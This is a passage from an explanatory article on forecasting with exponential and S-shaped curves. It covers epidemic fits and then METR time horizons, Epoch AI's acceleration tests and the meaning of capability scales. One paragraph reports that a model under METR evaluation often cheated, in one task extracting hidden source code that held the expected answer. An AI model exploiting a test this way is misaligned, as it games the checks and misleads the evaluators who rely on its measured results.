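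*Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) found that data often give a poor estimate of an epidemic's final size but a better estimate of the timing and height of its peak. The paper's models describe how a disease spreads, which gives forecasters information that an S-curve alone does not.

Tátrai and Várallyay (2020), in *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, fitted a close relative of the logistic curve to confirmed COVID-19 cases in every country with usable data up to 27 March 2020. They knew that early fits were unreliable and wanted a way to tell when to trust one, so they took Chinese provinces where the outbreak had already ended and refitted the curve to the first 10 days of data, then the first 11, and so on. The early fits usually put the ceiling 10 to 50 times too high, and later fits approached the true total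 over the next 10 to 20 days. They concluded that once the huge overestimates have passed, a forecast is reliable if the fitted ceiling is less than three times the current number of cases.

The United States passed this test with a ratio of 2.68. The fit gave a final total of 272,177 cases, with the halfway point on 28 March, one day after the data ended. By the rule, the true total should have been between half that number and the full number. Confirmed cases passed the predicted total about a week after the data ended. They stood at about half a million on 10 April, when the epidemic should have been 95 per cent complete, and eventually exceeded 100 million. Brazil had an even better ratio, 1.55, and a predicted total of 5,288 cases. It passed that total within four days and had more than seven million cases by the end of the year.

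Tátrai and Várallyay had assumed that testing and social behaviour would stay the same, and a curve fitted in March 2020 could not be expected to predict later waves. But the American and Brazilian forecasts failed within days, during the first wave. The rule judges a forecast by its fitted ceiling, so a fit whose ceiling is far too low looks reliable. This flaw would have been hard to see from the Chinese data, because early ceilings in the provinces had been too high and strict lockdowns had then ended the outbreaks. The rule was also based only on outbreaks that had already levelled off, and not every outbreak follows the curve so well. In South Korea, for which Tátrai and Várallyay gave no forecast, the trend broke around day 50.

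*Why is forecasting s-curves hard?* (2020) describes an animation in which Constance Crozier repeatedly fitted an S-curve as simulated data came in. The early forecasts were far off. The post compares this with a rule from drug research that the model will be poor unless the data reach at least 95 per cent of the drug's maximum effect. Drug researchers can often get such data by testing a higher dose, but forecasters have to wait until the trend is nearly complete, when there is little left to forecast.

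### Why a good fit does not identify the right curve

Fitting an exponential and a logistic curve to early data and keeping the closer fit does not reliably show which shape the growth will follow. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best logistic curve can never fit the same data worse than the best exponential. It usually fits slightly better, because its third parameter lets it follow the noise more closely. Statisticians correct for this by penalising each extra parameter. On early data the penalty will often favour the exponential, but this means only that the ceiling has not yet had a detectable effect.

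Forecasters also have many more than two curves to choose from. In *Technological Forecasting*, Meade and Islam (1998) found 29 models that researchers had recommended for forecasting the spread of technologies. They sorted the models into three classes by when the inflection point comes, and compared them by how well they fitted the data and how little their parameters changed when new data arrived. Using simulated data, they found it easier to identify a class of possible models than the best single one. Curves within a class can match closely over the observed data and still diverge afterward. Meade and Islam therefore combined the forecasts, and the combinations tended to do better than the individual models in them.

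Which of two curves fits the data better can depend on how the forecaster measures error. The usual method, least squares, picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors. When the errors are measured on raw values, an error of 7 counts the same whether the true value is 10 or 1,000, so the largest values, which are usually the latest, dominate the sum. Taking logarithms first makes an error of 10 per cent count the same at every value. The next table compares an exponential with an S-curve that has a ceiling of 150.

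| | Measured | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Year 2 | 4 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Year 4 | 16 | 16 | 20.0 |
| Year 6 | 57 | 64 | 57.1 |
| Sum of squared errors, raw values | | 49 | 19 |
| Sum of squared errors, logarithms to base 2 | | 0.03 | 0.59 |

The S-curve fits the raw values better because it almost matches the last and largest measurement. The exponential fits the logarithms better because its 12 per cent error on that measurement counts for less there than the S-curve's errors of about 40 per cent on each of the first two. Adjusting the S-curve could make it fit better than the exponential on both scales, but the best-fitting ceiling would generally still depend on the scale.

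Logarithms are the better choice if measurement errors tend to be a similar percentage at every level, and raw values are better if the errors tend to be a similar amount. Neither may be right for data such as case counts, and assumptions about the noise also affect how certain the result looks. Karami and colleagues calculated the growth rate from the full record of the 1918 epidemic under two such assumptions. The ends of the confidence interval were about 3 per cent apart under one and 14 per cent apart under the other.

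### What follows for the two sides

Data can favour one hypothesis over another only if they are more probable under one than under the other. Early in a trend, endless exponential growth and exponential growth towards a distant ceiling predict almost the same measurements, so a good exponential fit is no evidence against a later bend. It is evidence against a low ceiling, at least if the curve is logistic. In the first table, a quantity with a ceiling of 100 is already 24 per cent below the exponential after five years. If damping can start later than it does in a logistic curve, the data rule out much less.

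People who expect a slowdown cannot use early data to predict when it will come either. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* criticises a Wharton team for fitting an S-curve to METR's time horizons. That curve fits well, but an S-curve can fit any early exponential, so the good fit is no evidence that a bend is coming. Growth must end eventually, but this doesn't show when, because it is true whether the ceiling is twice the present value or a million times higher.

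### What can help

A forecaster can sometimes find the ceiling without fitting it. A disease cannot infect more people than there are, and epidemiologists can often do better than that. If each infected person would infect R₀ others in a population with no immunity, and people mix at random, infections start to decline once this many of the N people have had the disease:

N · (1 − 1/R₀)

An early estimate for Wuhan put R₀ at 2.2, which implies that an epidemic starts to decline once about 55 per cent of the population has been infected, or about 180 million people in the United States. This figure is rough because it counts infections rather than confirmed cases, ignores changes in behaviour, and leaves out infections that occur after the decline begins. But anyone who had calculated it in March 2020 would have known that nothing in the biology of the disease would stop it at 272,177 cases.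 Only a change in behaviour could have done that, and the forecast assumed that behaviour would not change.

Once the ceiling is known, the timing is easier to estimate. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* suggests drawing a pure exponential first and then judging how far the real curve will lag behind it. In the example with a ceiling of 1,000, the exponential reaches 500 just before year 9. The logistic curve gets there one doubling time later, and the curve whose damping starts at half the ceiling has no lag. The date therefore differs by only about a year between these two damping shapes. An error in the ceiling also changes the date fairly little, because a ceiling ten times as high delays the halfway point by only 3.3 doublings. But ceilings from outside the data can be badly wrong, as Hubbert's was for world oil.

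Another remedy is to measure what slows the growth. In one of their simulated epidemics, Karami and colleagues first fitted a model to new cases alone, then added the number of people currently infectious and the number who had recovered. The added data narrowed the confidence intervals substantially, especially for the rates of incubation and recovery, and partly made up for a short record. Counting new cases for longer would have taken more time to help, because those counts become informative about those rates only in the later phases of the epidemic.

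## Tests of exponential and S-shaped curves on AI data

Several teams have fitted curves to nearly the same measurements of AI progress and reached opposite conclusions. Most use METR's time horizons, which are themselves estimated with a statistical model.

### How METR fits its trend line

METR works in two steps. It first finds each AI system's time horizon, h, by fitting this curve to its success rates:

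p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success on a task that takes a skilled human time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR then takes the AI systems that set a record on release and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

log₂ h = a + b · (release date)

The doubling time is 1/b. On the original data the line accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the logarithms.

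METR's January 2026 re-estimate gave doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Growth is faster for later starting dates, so the trend bends upward even on a logarithmic axis. An S-curve that had begun to flatten would bend downward. But the shorter periods contain fewer models, which makes their slopes less certain.

### The March 2026 correction and the limits of the tasks

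Until 3 March 2026, METR's software penalised large values of β. This common technique, called regularisation, is meant to keep estimates from becoming extreme. METR (2026) explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that the penalty was a mistake. It made the success curves too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so the trend looked slightly steeper than it was. Removing the penalty cut recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent, which is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months.

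A bigger problem is that the best models have nearly outgrown the tasks. The suite has about 230 of them, and none takes a human more than 30 hours. In January METR had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR (2026) reported the following month that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. A model that passes most of the long tasks leaves few failures from which to estimate where its success rate drops to one half. The estimate then depends on choices that hardly matter for weaker models, as METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate:

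| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

The second row shows a shorter horizon despite a better record. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the standard formula can fit those failures only with a shallow curve, which falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length. Without the failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

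The adjustment for errors in the human times addresses another bias. METR estimates that a single person's time on a task is within a factor of three of the true length in about 80 per cent of cases. With errors this large, the longest recorded times tend to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR warns against relying on the adjusted figures because the size of the correction is very uncertain.

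All these alternatives lower the newest horizon, so the higher estimate could hide the start of a slowdown. But the differences are too small to produce the trend. A doubling time of 89 days gives 8.2 doublings in two years. If the last horizon is too long by the full difference between the first and last rows of the table, about 1.2 doublings, seven doublings remain and the doubling time is still about 104 days.

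METR learns much more from a new task than from another attempt at an old one, because an AI's attempts at the same task usually have the same outcome. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that when an AI attempted a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases. If attempts were independent, the figure would have been about 60 per cent.

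Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's standard method assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, but they let the data determine the shape of this relationship. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Their version predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 measures they used. It changed the estimates most for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, including GPT-4o from May 2024, so METR's trend since 2024 starts from some of its least secure estimates. They do not challenge the finding that horizons have grown exponentially, and their method does not assume it, because it calculates horizons without using release dates.

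### A single S-curve through fifteen models

The best-known statistical case against METR's exponential is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), by Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), minimising the squared errors in the raw horizons rather than in their logarithms. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

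They presented this as contradicting METR's statement that an S-curve's inflection point would lie far in the future. However, METR's original analysis used different data, with models only up to March 2025, before the new curve bends, so the two results need not conflict.

The new curve also implies a ceiling, since a logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. METR had estimated horizons of about an hour and a half for o3, released in April 2025, and just under two hours for Grok 4, released that July. Doubling these estimates puts the ceiling between three and four hours.

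Ge and colleagues compared the mean squared errors of this curve and four others on the same 15 models. The square root of a curve's mean squared error gives its typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Criterion used for the fit | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Squared error in raw horizons | 27 | 5 min |
| Two S-curves multiplied | Likelihood of the task results | 204 | 14 min |
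| METR's exponential | Squared error in logarithms | 340 | 18 min |
| Two splines multiplied | Likelihood of the task results | 512 | 23 min |
| Two exponentials multiplied | Likelihood of the task results | 2,875 | 54 min |

A spline is a flexible curve made of joined polynomial pieces. The single S-curve has by far the lowest error in the table, but it is the only curve that was fitted by minimising that error. This error measure also gives most of the weight to the latest models. An error of five minutes is about 3 per cent of the longest horizon in the data, but more than GPT-4's entire horizon.

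The last row shows how much the method of fitting matters. The product of two exponentials reduces to METR's curve when the second exponential contributes nothing, so a different fit could have lowered its error to 340 or less. Its much larger error therefore cannot be due to exponential growth alone. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the curves were fitted to optimise different things, that some curves have more parameters than others, and that all the errors were measured on data used in the fitting.

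### Two S-curves multiplied together

Their second model has a stronger rationale. It treats AI capability as the product of two technologies: the base model, which developers improve with more data and larger networks, and reasoning, the training that teaches a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. In simplified form,

h = c · B · (1 + g·R)

B and R are S-curves that depend on the release date, c and g are constants, and R applies only to models that use reasoning. The components are multiplied to reflect the idea that reasoning boosts what the base model can do. Ge and colleagues fitted this model directly to the successes and failures on METR's tasks. The base component had its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and they projected that the reasoning component would reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026.

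On this account, base models produced the early exponential growth and then slowed, and reasoning took over just in time to keep the overall curve rising. This is Kurzweil's picture of stacked S-curves, though what will succeed reasoning is an open question. Without another breakthrough as large, growth ends when reasoning levels off.

They support the idea with a theorem about the product of any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. While all the curves are in their early phase, each grows exponentially and their growth rates add, so three equal components together grow three times as fast as one. When the first levels off, the combined rate falls to twice that of a single component, and when the second levels off, it falls to the rate of one. After the last inflection point, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

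The theorem shows that growth can continue through several slowdowns and still end, but that growth is not a steady exponential. With three components, the doubling time rises to one and a half times its original length after the first component levels off, and to three times after the second. METR's doubling times instead became shorter. The fitted model can match that because reasoning adds nothing until the first reasoning models appear, and then raises the growth rate. The theorem assumes that every component is growing from the start.

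Ge and colleagues say they have not validated the multiplication, and that two components leave out other sources of progress. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats the claims about both models, including that the simple curve's inflection point has already passed. It also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

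### What later models showed

METR published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 that contradicted the single S-curve on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint appeared. METR's January table listed the horizon as 320 minutes. Even if the March correction reduced this by the full 20 per cent, it would still be more than four hours, above the curve's ceiling.

Eleven days after the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon is almost twelve hours. The lower end of its confidence interval and the lowest estimate in the table of alternative analyses are both about five hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of about sixteen hours or more. The newer estimates come from a larger set of tasks than Ge and colleagues used, but that difference cannot plausibly explain a gap this wide.

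In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander lists the episode first among his examples of people who expected a trend to flatten too early. His criticism is fair for the single curve, although Ge and colleagues had not offered that curve as a rigorous forecast. The essay does not discuss their second model separately.

METR's original trend line did not predict these horizons either. On METR's current suite, GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a horizon of about three hours. If horizons had doubled every seven months, they would have reached five and a half hours by February 2026, less than half the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The new models are therefore evidence against an early plateau and for faster growth, though the wide confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 also includes the slower trend.

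The second model's projection stays close to METR's original line until about 3 July 2026 and flattens only afterwards, so releases up to May could not show whether the predicted plateau was real. They do suggest that the fitted curve was too low. If the model's reasoning component was halfway to its limit in June 2026, the whole curve could rise to only about twice its June level. METR's original line would have been at roughly four to six hours then, so the ceiling would be around ten hours. Claude Mythos Preview had already passed that.

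METR then had trouble measuring the models that would have settled the question. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, which it detected more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. If such runs count as successes, the time horizon measures skill at exploiting the test, but counting them as failures may deny the model credit for tasks it could have solved honestly.

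Kinniment and colleagues published a new measurement in METR's update of 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, METR had added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can complete tasks of about a work week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon doubled 1.7 times in the seven months between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, or once every four months.

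That is hard to reconcile with a plateau at around ten hours, so the second model, as fitted, now looks wrong too. The evidence against it is weaker than the evidence against the single curve, because the figures are second-hand, the tasks have changed and some human times are estimates. The more general idea of multiplied S-curves could still be right, since another component may have arrived, or reasoning may have a higher ceiling than the data up to November 2025 suggested.

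### Epoch AI's out-of-sample test

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used an out-of-sample test to compare the curves, avoiding the weakness that Ge and colleagues had admitted in their own comparison.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. In the formulas, y is the score and t is the time since the first observation. For the METR measure, y is a logarithm, so a straight line means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means that it grows double exponentially.

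| Candidate | Form | Could it register a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | No |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Yes, if the reasoning line were flatter |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | Yes, if the second part were flatter |
| Line with a logarithmic term | y = a + t(b + c·ln t), c ≥ 0 | No |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct², c ≥ 0 | No |
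| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | No |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct), c > 0 | No |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | No |

Epoch AI tested the candidates by hindcasting, as Nagy and colleagues had done for technology costs, and moved the cut-off date forward by one observation at a time. For the time horizons the first cut-off was January 2024. The main measure was the error over the next six months,

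√( average of (predicted y − actual y)² )

which Epoch AI then averaged over all the cut-off dates. On METR's data, which Epoch AI put into natural logarithms, an error of 0.69 means that the forecast was wrong by one doubling. Epoch AI had chosen the six-month period in advance, as a compromise between a real forecasting distance and the short record.

It also checked whether the top-ranked curve depended on a few observations, by leaving out single models or blocks of data and repeating the ranking. It prepared each dataset in four ways, for example with only record-setting models or with all main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

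The results were strong evidence that progress since 2023 on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. The reasoning split predicted best overall, with reasoning models starting with a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several curves that bend continuously upward also did well on individual measures, so the test supports acceleration but does not determine its exact form or rate.

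WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. In that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and recent training has not focused on these conditions. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

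None of the eight candidates levels off, so the test did not compare exponential growth with S-shaped growth. Six of them cannot slow down. The other two could have shown a recent slowdown, but the reasoning split succeeded with a steeper second line, which is evidence that progress had not slowed. Adding an S-curve would have helped only if the ceiling were low, since a distant ceiling hardly affects a six-month forecast.

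The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, because Epoch AI included it after reasoning models had become the obvious explanation for the surge. A forecaster at the start of 2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them.

### Explanations for the acceleration

Both Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues attribute the recent gains to reasoning models, but Epoch AI describes the gains with a steeper line, while Ge and colleagues describe them with a new S-curve that will flatten. The early part of such an S-curve looks like a steeper line on a logarithmic axis, so both descriptions could be right about the data up to April 2026.

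*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January data, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. It estimated that time horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributed the difference to reinforcement learning, the training by reward that produces reasoning models. Developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but once it is a large part, that spending can grow only about as fast as the budgets themselves. The doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports is also equivalent to about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

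AI's contribution to AI research could instead speed up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that AI itself accounted for most of the change and that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

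The case for acceleration depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change in the rate of progress, could explain the results from public models alone, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

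## How the choice of measure makes AI progress look linear or exponential

Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's time horizons before testing them for acceleration, so horizons that doubled at a constant rate counted as steady progress. If it had used the hours themselves, the same doubling would have counted as acceleration. Epoch AI explains that the logarithm puts progress on an approximately linear scale. This is convenient for fitting curves, but it doesn't show whether the hours or their logarithm is the better measure of AI capability, and so whether progress should be called exponential or linear.

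### Two pictures of the same models

The ECI has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, which Epoch AI fixed by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. GPT-5's horizon is about three hours, so the horizon that goes with any other score is roughly

h = 3 hours · 2^((ECI − 150)/5)

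The table applies this formula. Its horizons are calculated, not measured.

| ECI | Time horizon | Increase in horizon | Logarithm (base 2) of the minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 11 min | | 3.5 |
| 135 | 23 min | 11 min | 4.5 |
| 140 | 45 min | 23 min | 5.5 |
| 145 | 90 min | 45 min | 6.5 |
| 150 | 180 min | 90 min | 7.5 |
| 155 | 360 min | 180 min | 8.5 |

If AI gains 5 points on the ECI in each equal period, a chart of the ECI shows a straight line and a chart of the horizon in minutes shows an exponential curve. Plotting the logarithm of the horizon turns that curve into a straight line.

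The two measures are related this way because they use the same equation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI, gives a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. METR's success curve, p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), can be rewritten as

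p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

In METR's model, the logarithm of the time horizon takes the place of Epoch AI's capability term C, and the logarithm of the task's length takes the place of the difficulty term D. Epoch AI plots C directly, while METR converts its capability term into hours by raising e to that power. The same steady progress therefore appears as a straight line on Epoch AI's scale and as exponential growth in METR's hours.

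### Why the steps on an axis matter

On an interval scale, one unit is the same amount everywhere. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise as going from 20 to 30. Converting to Fahrenheit multiplies every value by 1.8 and adds 32, so equal steps stay equal and a straight line stays straight. Taking the logarithm also keeps the values in order, but it changes the relative size of the steps, so it can turn a curve into a straight line.

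Critics of charts of AI progress argue that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. If they are right, whether progress looks linear or exponential may depend on the measure rather than the AI. A pupil who scores 80 per cent in a French exam is probably better at French than one who scores 40 per cent, but it would be odd to call the first pupil twice as good. The exam ranks the pupils but doesn't measure how far apart they are. A score can measure the pace of AI progress only if differences in score are proportional to differences in ability, both in the skill tested and in whatever broader ability people want to know about.

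Treating hours of time horizon as units of capability has strange results, even though an hour is a real unit and zero hours is a real zero. In January, METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and it later estimated 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that single upgrade was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5. Few people would describe the history of AI that way. This is a reason to doubt that capability is proportional to hours, though it doesn't prove that the logarithm is the right measure.

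### Benchmark scores and Elo ratings

An ordinary benchmark score cannot go below 0 or above 100 per cent. Suppose capability rises in equal steps, from three units below a benchmark's difficulty to three units above it, and α is 1. The scores are then 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95 per cent. The gains per step are 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points, so steady progress looks like acceleration followed by a plateau. Flattening scores on a benchmark are therefore poor evidence that AI capability is levelling off.

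Elo ratings, which chess players use, have no upper limit. They are also the basis of some AI rankings in which users choose the better of two answers. The chance that player A beats player B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

In the Elo rating system, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Across players rated 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800, skill rises linearly when measured by rating but exponentially when measured by the odds of beating a given opponent, which grow tenfold at each step.

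Elo points are equal steps in the sense that, if the formula holds, an extra 100 points always multiplies the odds of beating any given opponent by about 1.8. They are therefore a good measure of winning, but not necessarily of anything else. A runner who is always 1 per cent faster than a rival wins every race, so a rating calculated from those races would widen the gap between them without limit. Similarly, an AI's answers may be only slightly better than a rival's each time, even if users almost always prefer them.

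### What the ECI assumes

Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with ECI points. The anchors at 130 and 150 are arbitrary but harmless, because moving them is like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The spacing of the points depends on the S-shaped function σ, which statisticians call the link function.

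*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* justifies this choice because a benchmark passes smoothly from being too hard for AI models to being too easy, and because benchmark scores generally follow a rough S-curve over time. Both reasons are sensible, but the second partly builds a straight line into the index. If a score follows a logistic curve over time, and the index models it as a logistic function of capability, then capability has to rise in a straight line. The index can still register faster progress, because models may pass through successive benchmarks more quickly.

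The benchmark results cannot show that C is the right scale. Define a new capability score s = e^C and a new difficulty d = e^D. The ECI equation then becomes

score / (1 − score) = (s/d)^α

For every model on every benchmark, this version predicts the same score as the original. If C rises in a straight line, s grows exponentially. Anyone who prefers C to s therefore needs a reason other than how well it fits the scores.

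A sudden change of pace is harder to attribute to the choice of measure. Converting smoothly from one measure to another can bend a straight line only gradually, so it cannot create a corner. If the slope abruptly doubles on one measure, it also doubles at that moment on every smoothly related measure. This strengthens Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, at least if the change was as sudden as its description of the trend as two straight lines suggests.

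The apparent acceleration could still come from how progress is measured. Critics point out that many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared around the same time as reasoning models. If these benchmarks separate models more sharply than the older ones did, constant progress could look like acceleration. METR's suite also combines several sets of tasks of different lengths, so its results and the ECI could share the same distortion. WeirdML V2, a single test, showed no acceleration. That fits the critics' explanation, but it also fits Epoch AI's suggestion that the test's restrictions keep reasoning models from using their strengths. Recalculating the ECI with only the benchmarks that existed before each model would help to distinguish between these explanations.

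### What a minute of human time means to an AI

Longer tasks are usually harder, but difficulty need not rise evenly with length. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how the difficulty of tasks for AI varies with the time they take humans. On a logarithmic scale of human time, difficulty rises in nearly a straight line, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

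Because of the flat stretch, an AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar chances of success across tasks of every length. The chances differ much more between other AI systems whose horizons are a similar factor apart. Equal distances on METR's logarithmic chart therefore do not always represent equal gains in ability, even on METR's own tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian also gave each AI an ability score that does not have to be converted into human time. After they shifted and stretched these scores to match METR's scale, the scores accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons, a closer match than their own improved horizons achieved. METR's chart may therefore in effect show ability on these tasks, with labels in minutes that are somewhat wrong in the middle.

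METR's horizons have still risen exponentially, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute. But they warn that the time humans take on a task could become a worse guide to its difficulty for tasks longer than those in METR's present suite. In other fields, human time can already be a poor guide. They cite METR's finding that it had little correlation with AI success on video-understanding tasks, and another team's similar result for a broad range of work tasks.

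Human psychology may also help explain the exponential growth. If the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, the length of the tasks that an AI can complete will grow exponentially as it improves in equal steps of difficulty. The growth in working time is then real, but it partly reflects how people slow down on harder problems. Someone who pays for work by the hour might still care more about the hours than the difficulty.

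### How small gains in reliability lengthen tasks

Longer tasks give an AI more chances to fail, which suggests another explanation. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that each AI has a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance of failing during each minute of a task, with task length measured by how long a human would take. The time horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An AI that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks and an eighth of the time on three-hour tasks.

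The same idea can be put in terms of steps. If an AI completes each step with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50 per cent success rate, n is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, as long as errors are rare. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of the task:

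| Success per step | Gain in percentage points | Error rate per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | | 10% | 7 |
| 95% | 5 | 5% | 14 |
| 97.5% | 2.5 | 2.5% | 27 |
| 98.75% | 1.25 | 1.25% | 55 |
| 99.375% | 0.625 | 0.625% | 111 |

If each row is one year, success per step levels off towards 100 per cent, while task length doubles every year. Companies would report the same improvement as diminishing returns if they tested their AI only on single steps, and as exponential growth if they tested it on whole projects.

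Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words with a number for each, and told it word by word which numbers to add to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, was getting fewer than half of the totals right within 15 turns. Larger models generally lasted longer than smaller ones. In a separate test, in which models could reason before answering and had to handle many additions at once, GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

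The experiments also showed that models without step-by-step reasoning made more mistakes when the conversation history already contained mistakes, which violates the simple formula's assumption that errors are independent. Reasoning models did not have this problem. The formula also ignores that an AI can notice and correct its errors in real tasks.

Ord later gave up the constant hazard rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton showing that AI agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which for a task of length t and a 50 per cent horizon of h can be written as

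p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

A constant hazard rate corresponds to k = 1. Hamilton found a k of about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. If people and AI agents had the same 50 per cent horizon, people would therefore do better than AI on tasks much longer than that horizon and worse on much shorter ones.

The value of k strongly affects the time horizon at high reliability. If the 50 per cent horizon is 12 hours, the 99 per cent horizon is about ten minutes with a constant hazard rate (k = 1) but only 37 seconds with a k of 0.6. Ord adds that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99 per cent horizon about twenty times as long, so the data leave that horizon very uncertain.

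The growth rate is more certain than these levels. Hamilton found that k had changed little as models improved, and that almost all the improvement came from a parameter that multiplies the horizon at every success rate by the same factor. If this continues, the 99 per cent horizon will double as often as the 50 per cent horizon, whatever its length today. The hazard-rate model explains how a lower error rate lets models complete longer tasks, but not why the error rate has kept halving or how long that will continue.

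### Exponential inputs and diminishing returns

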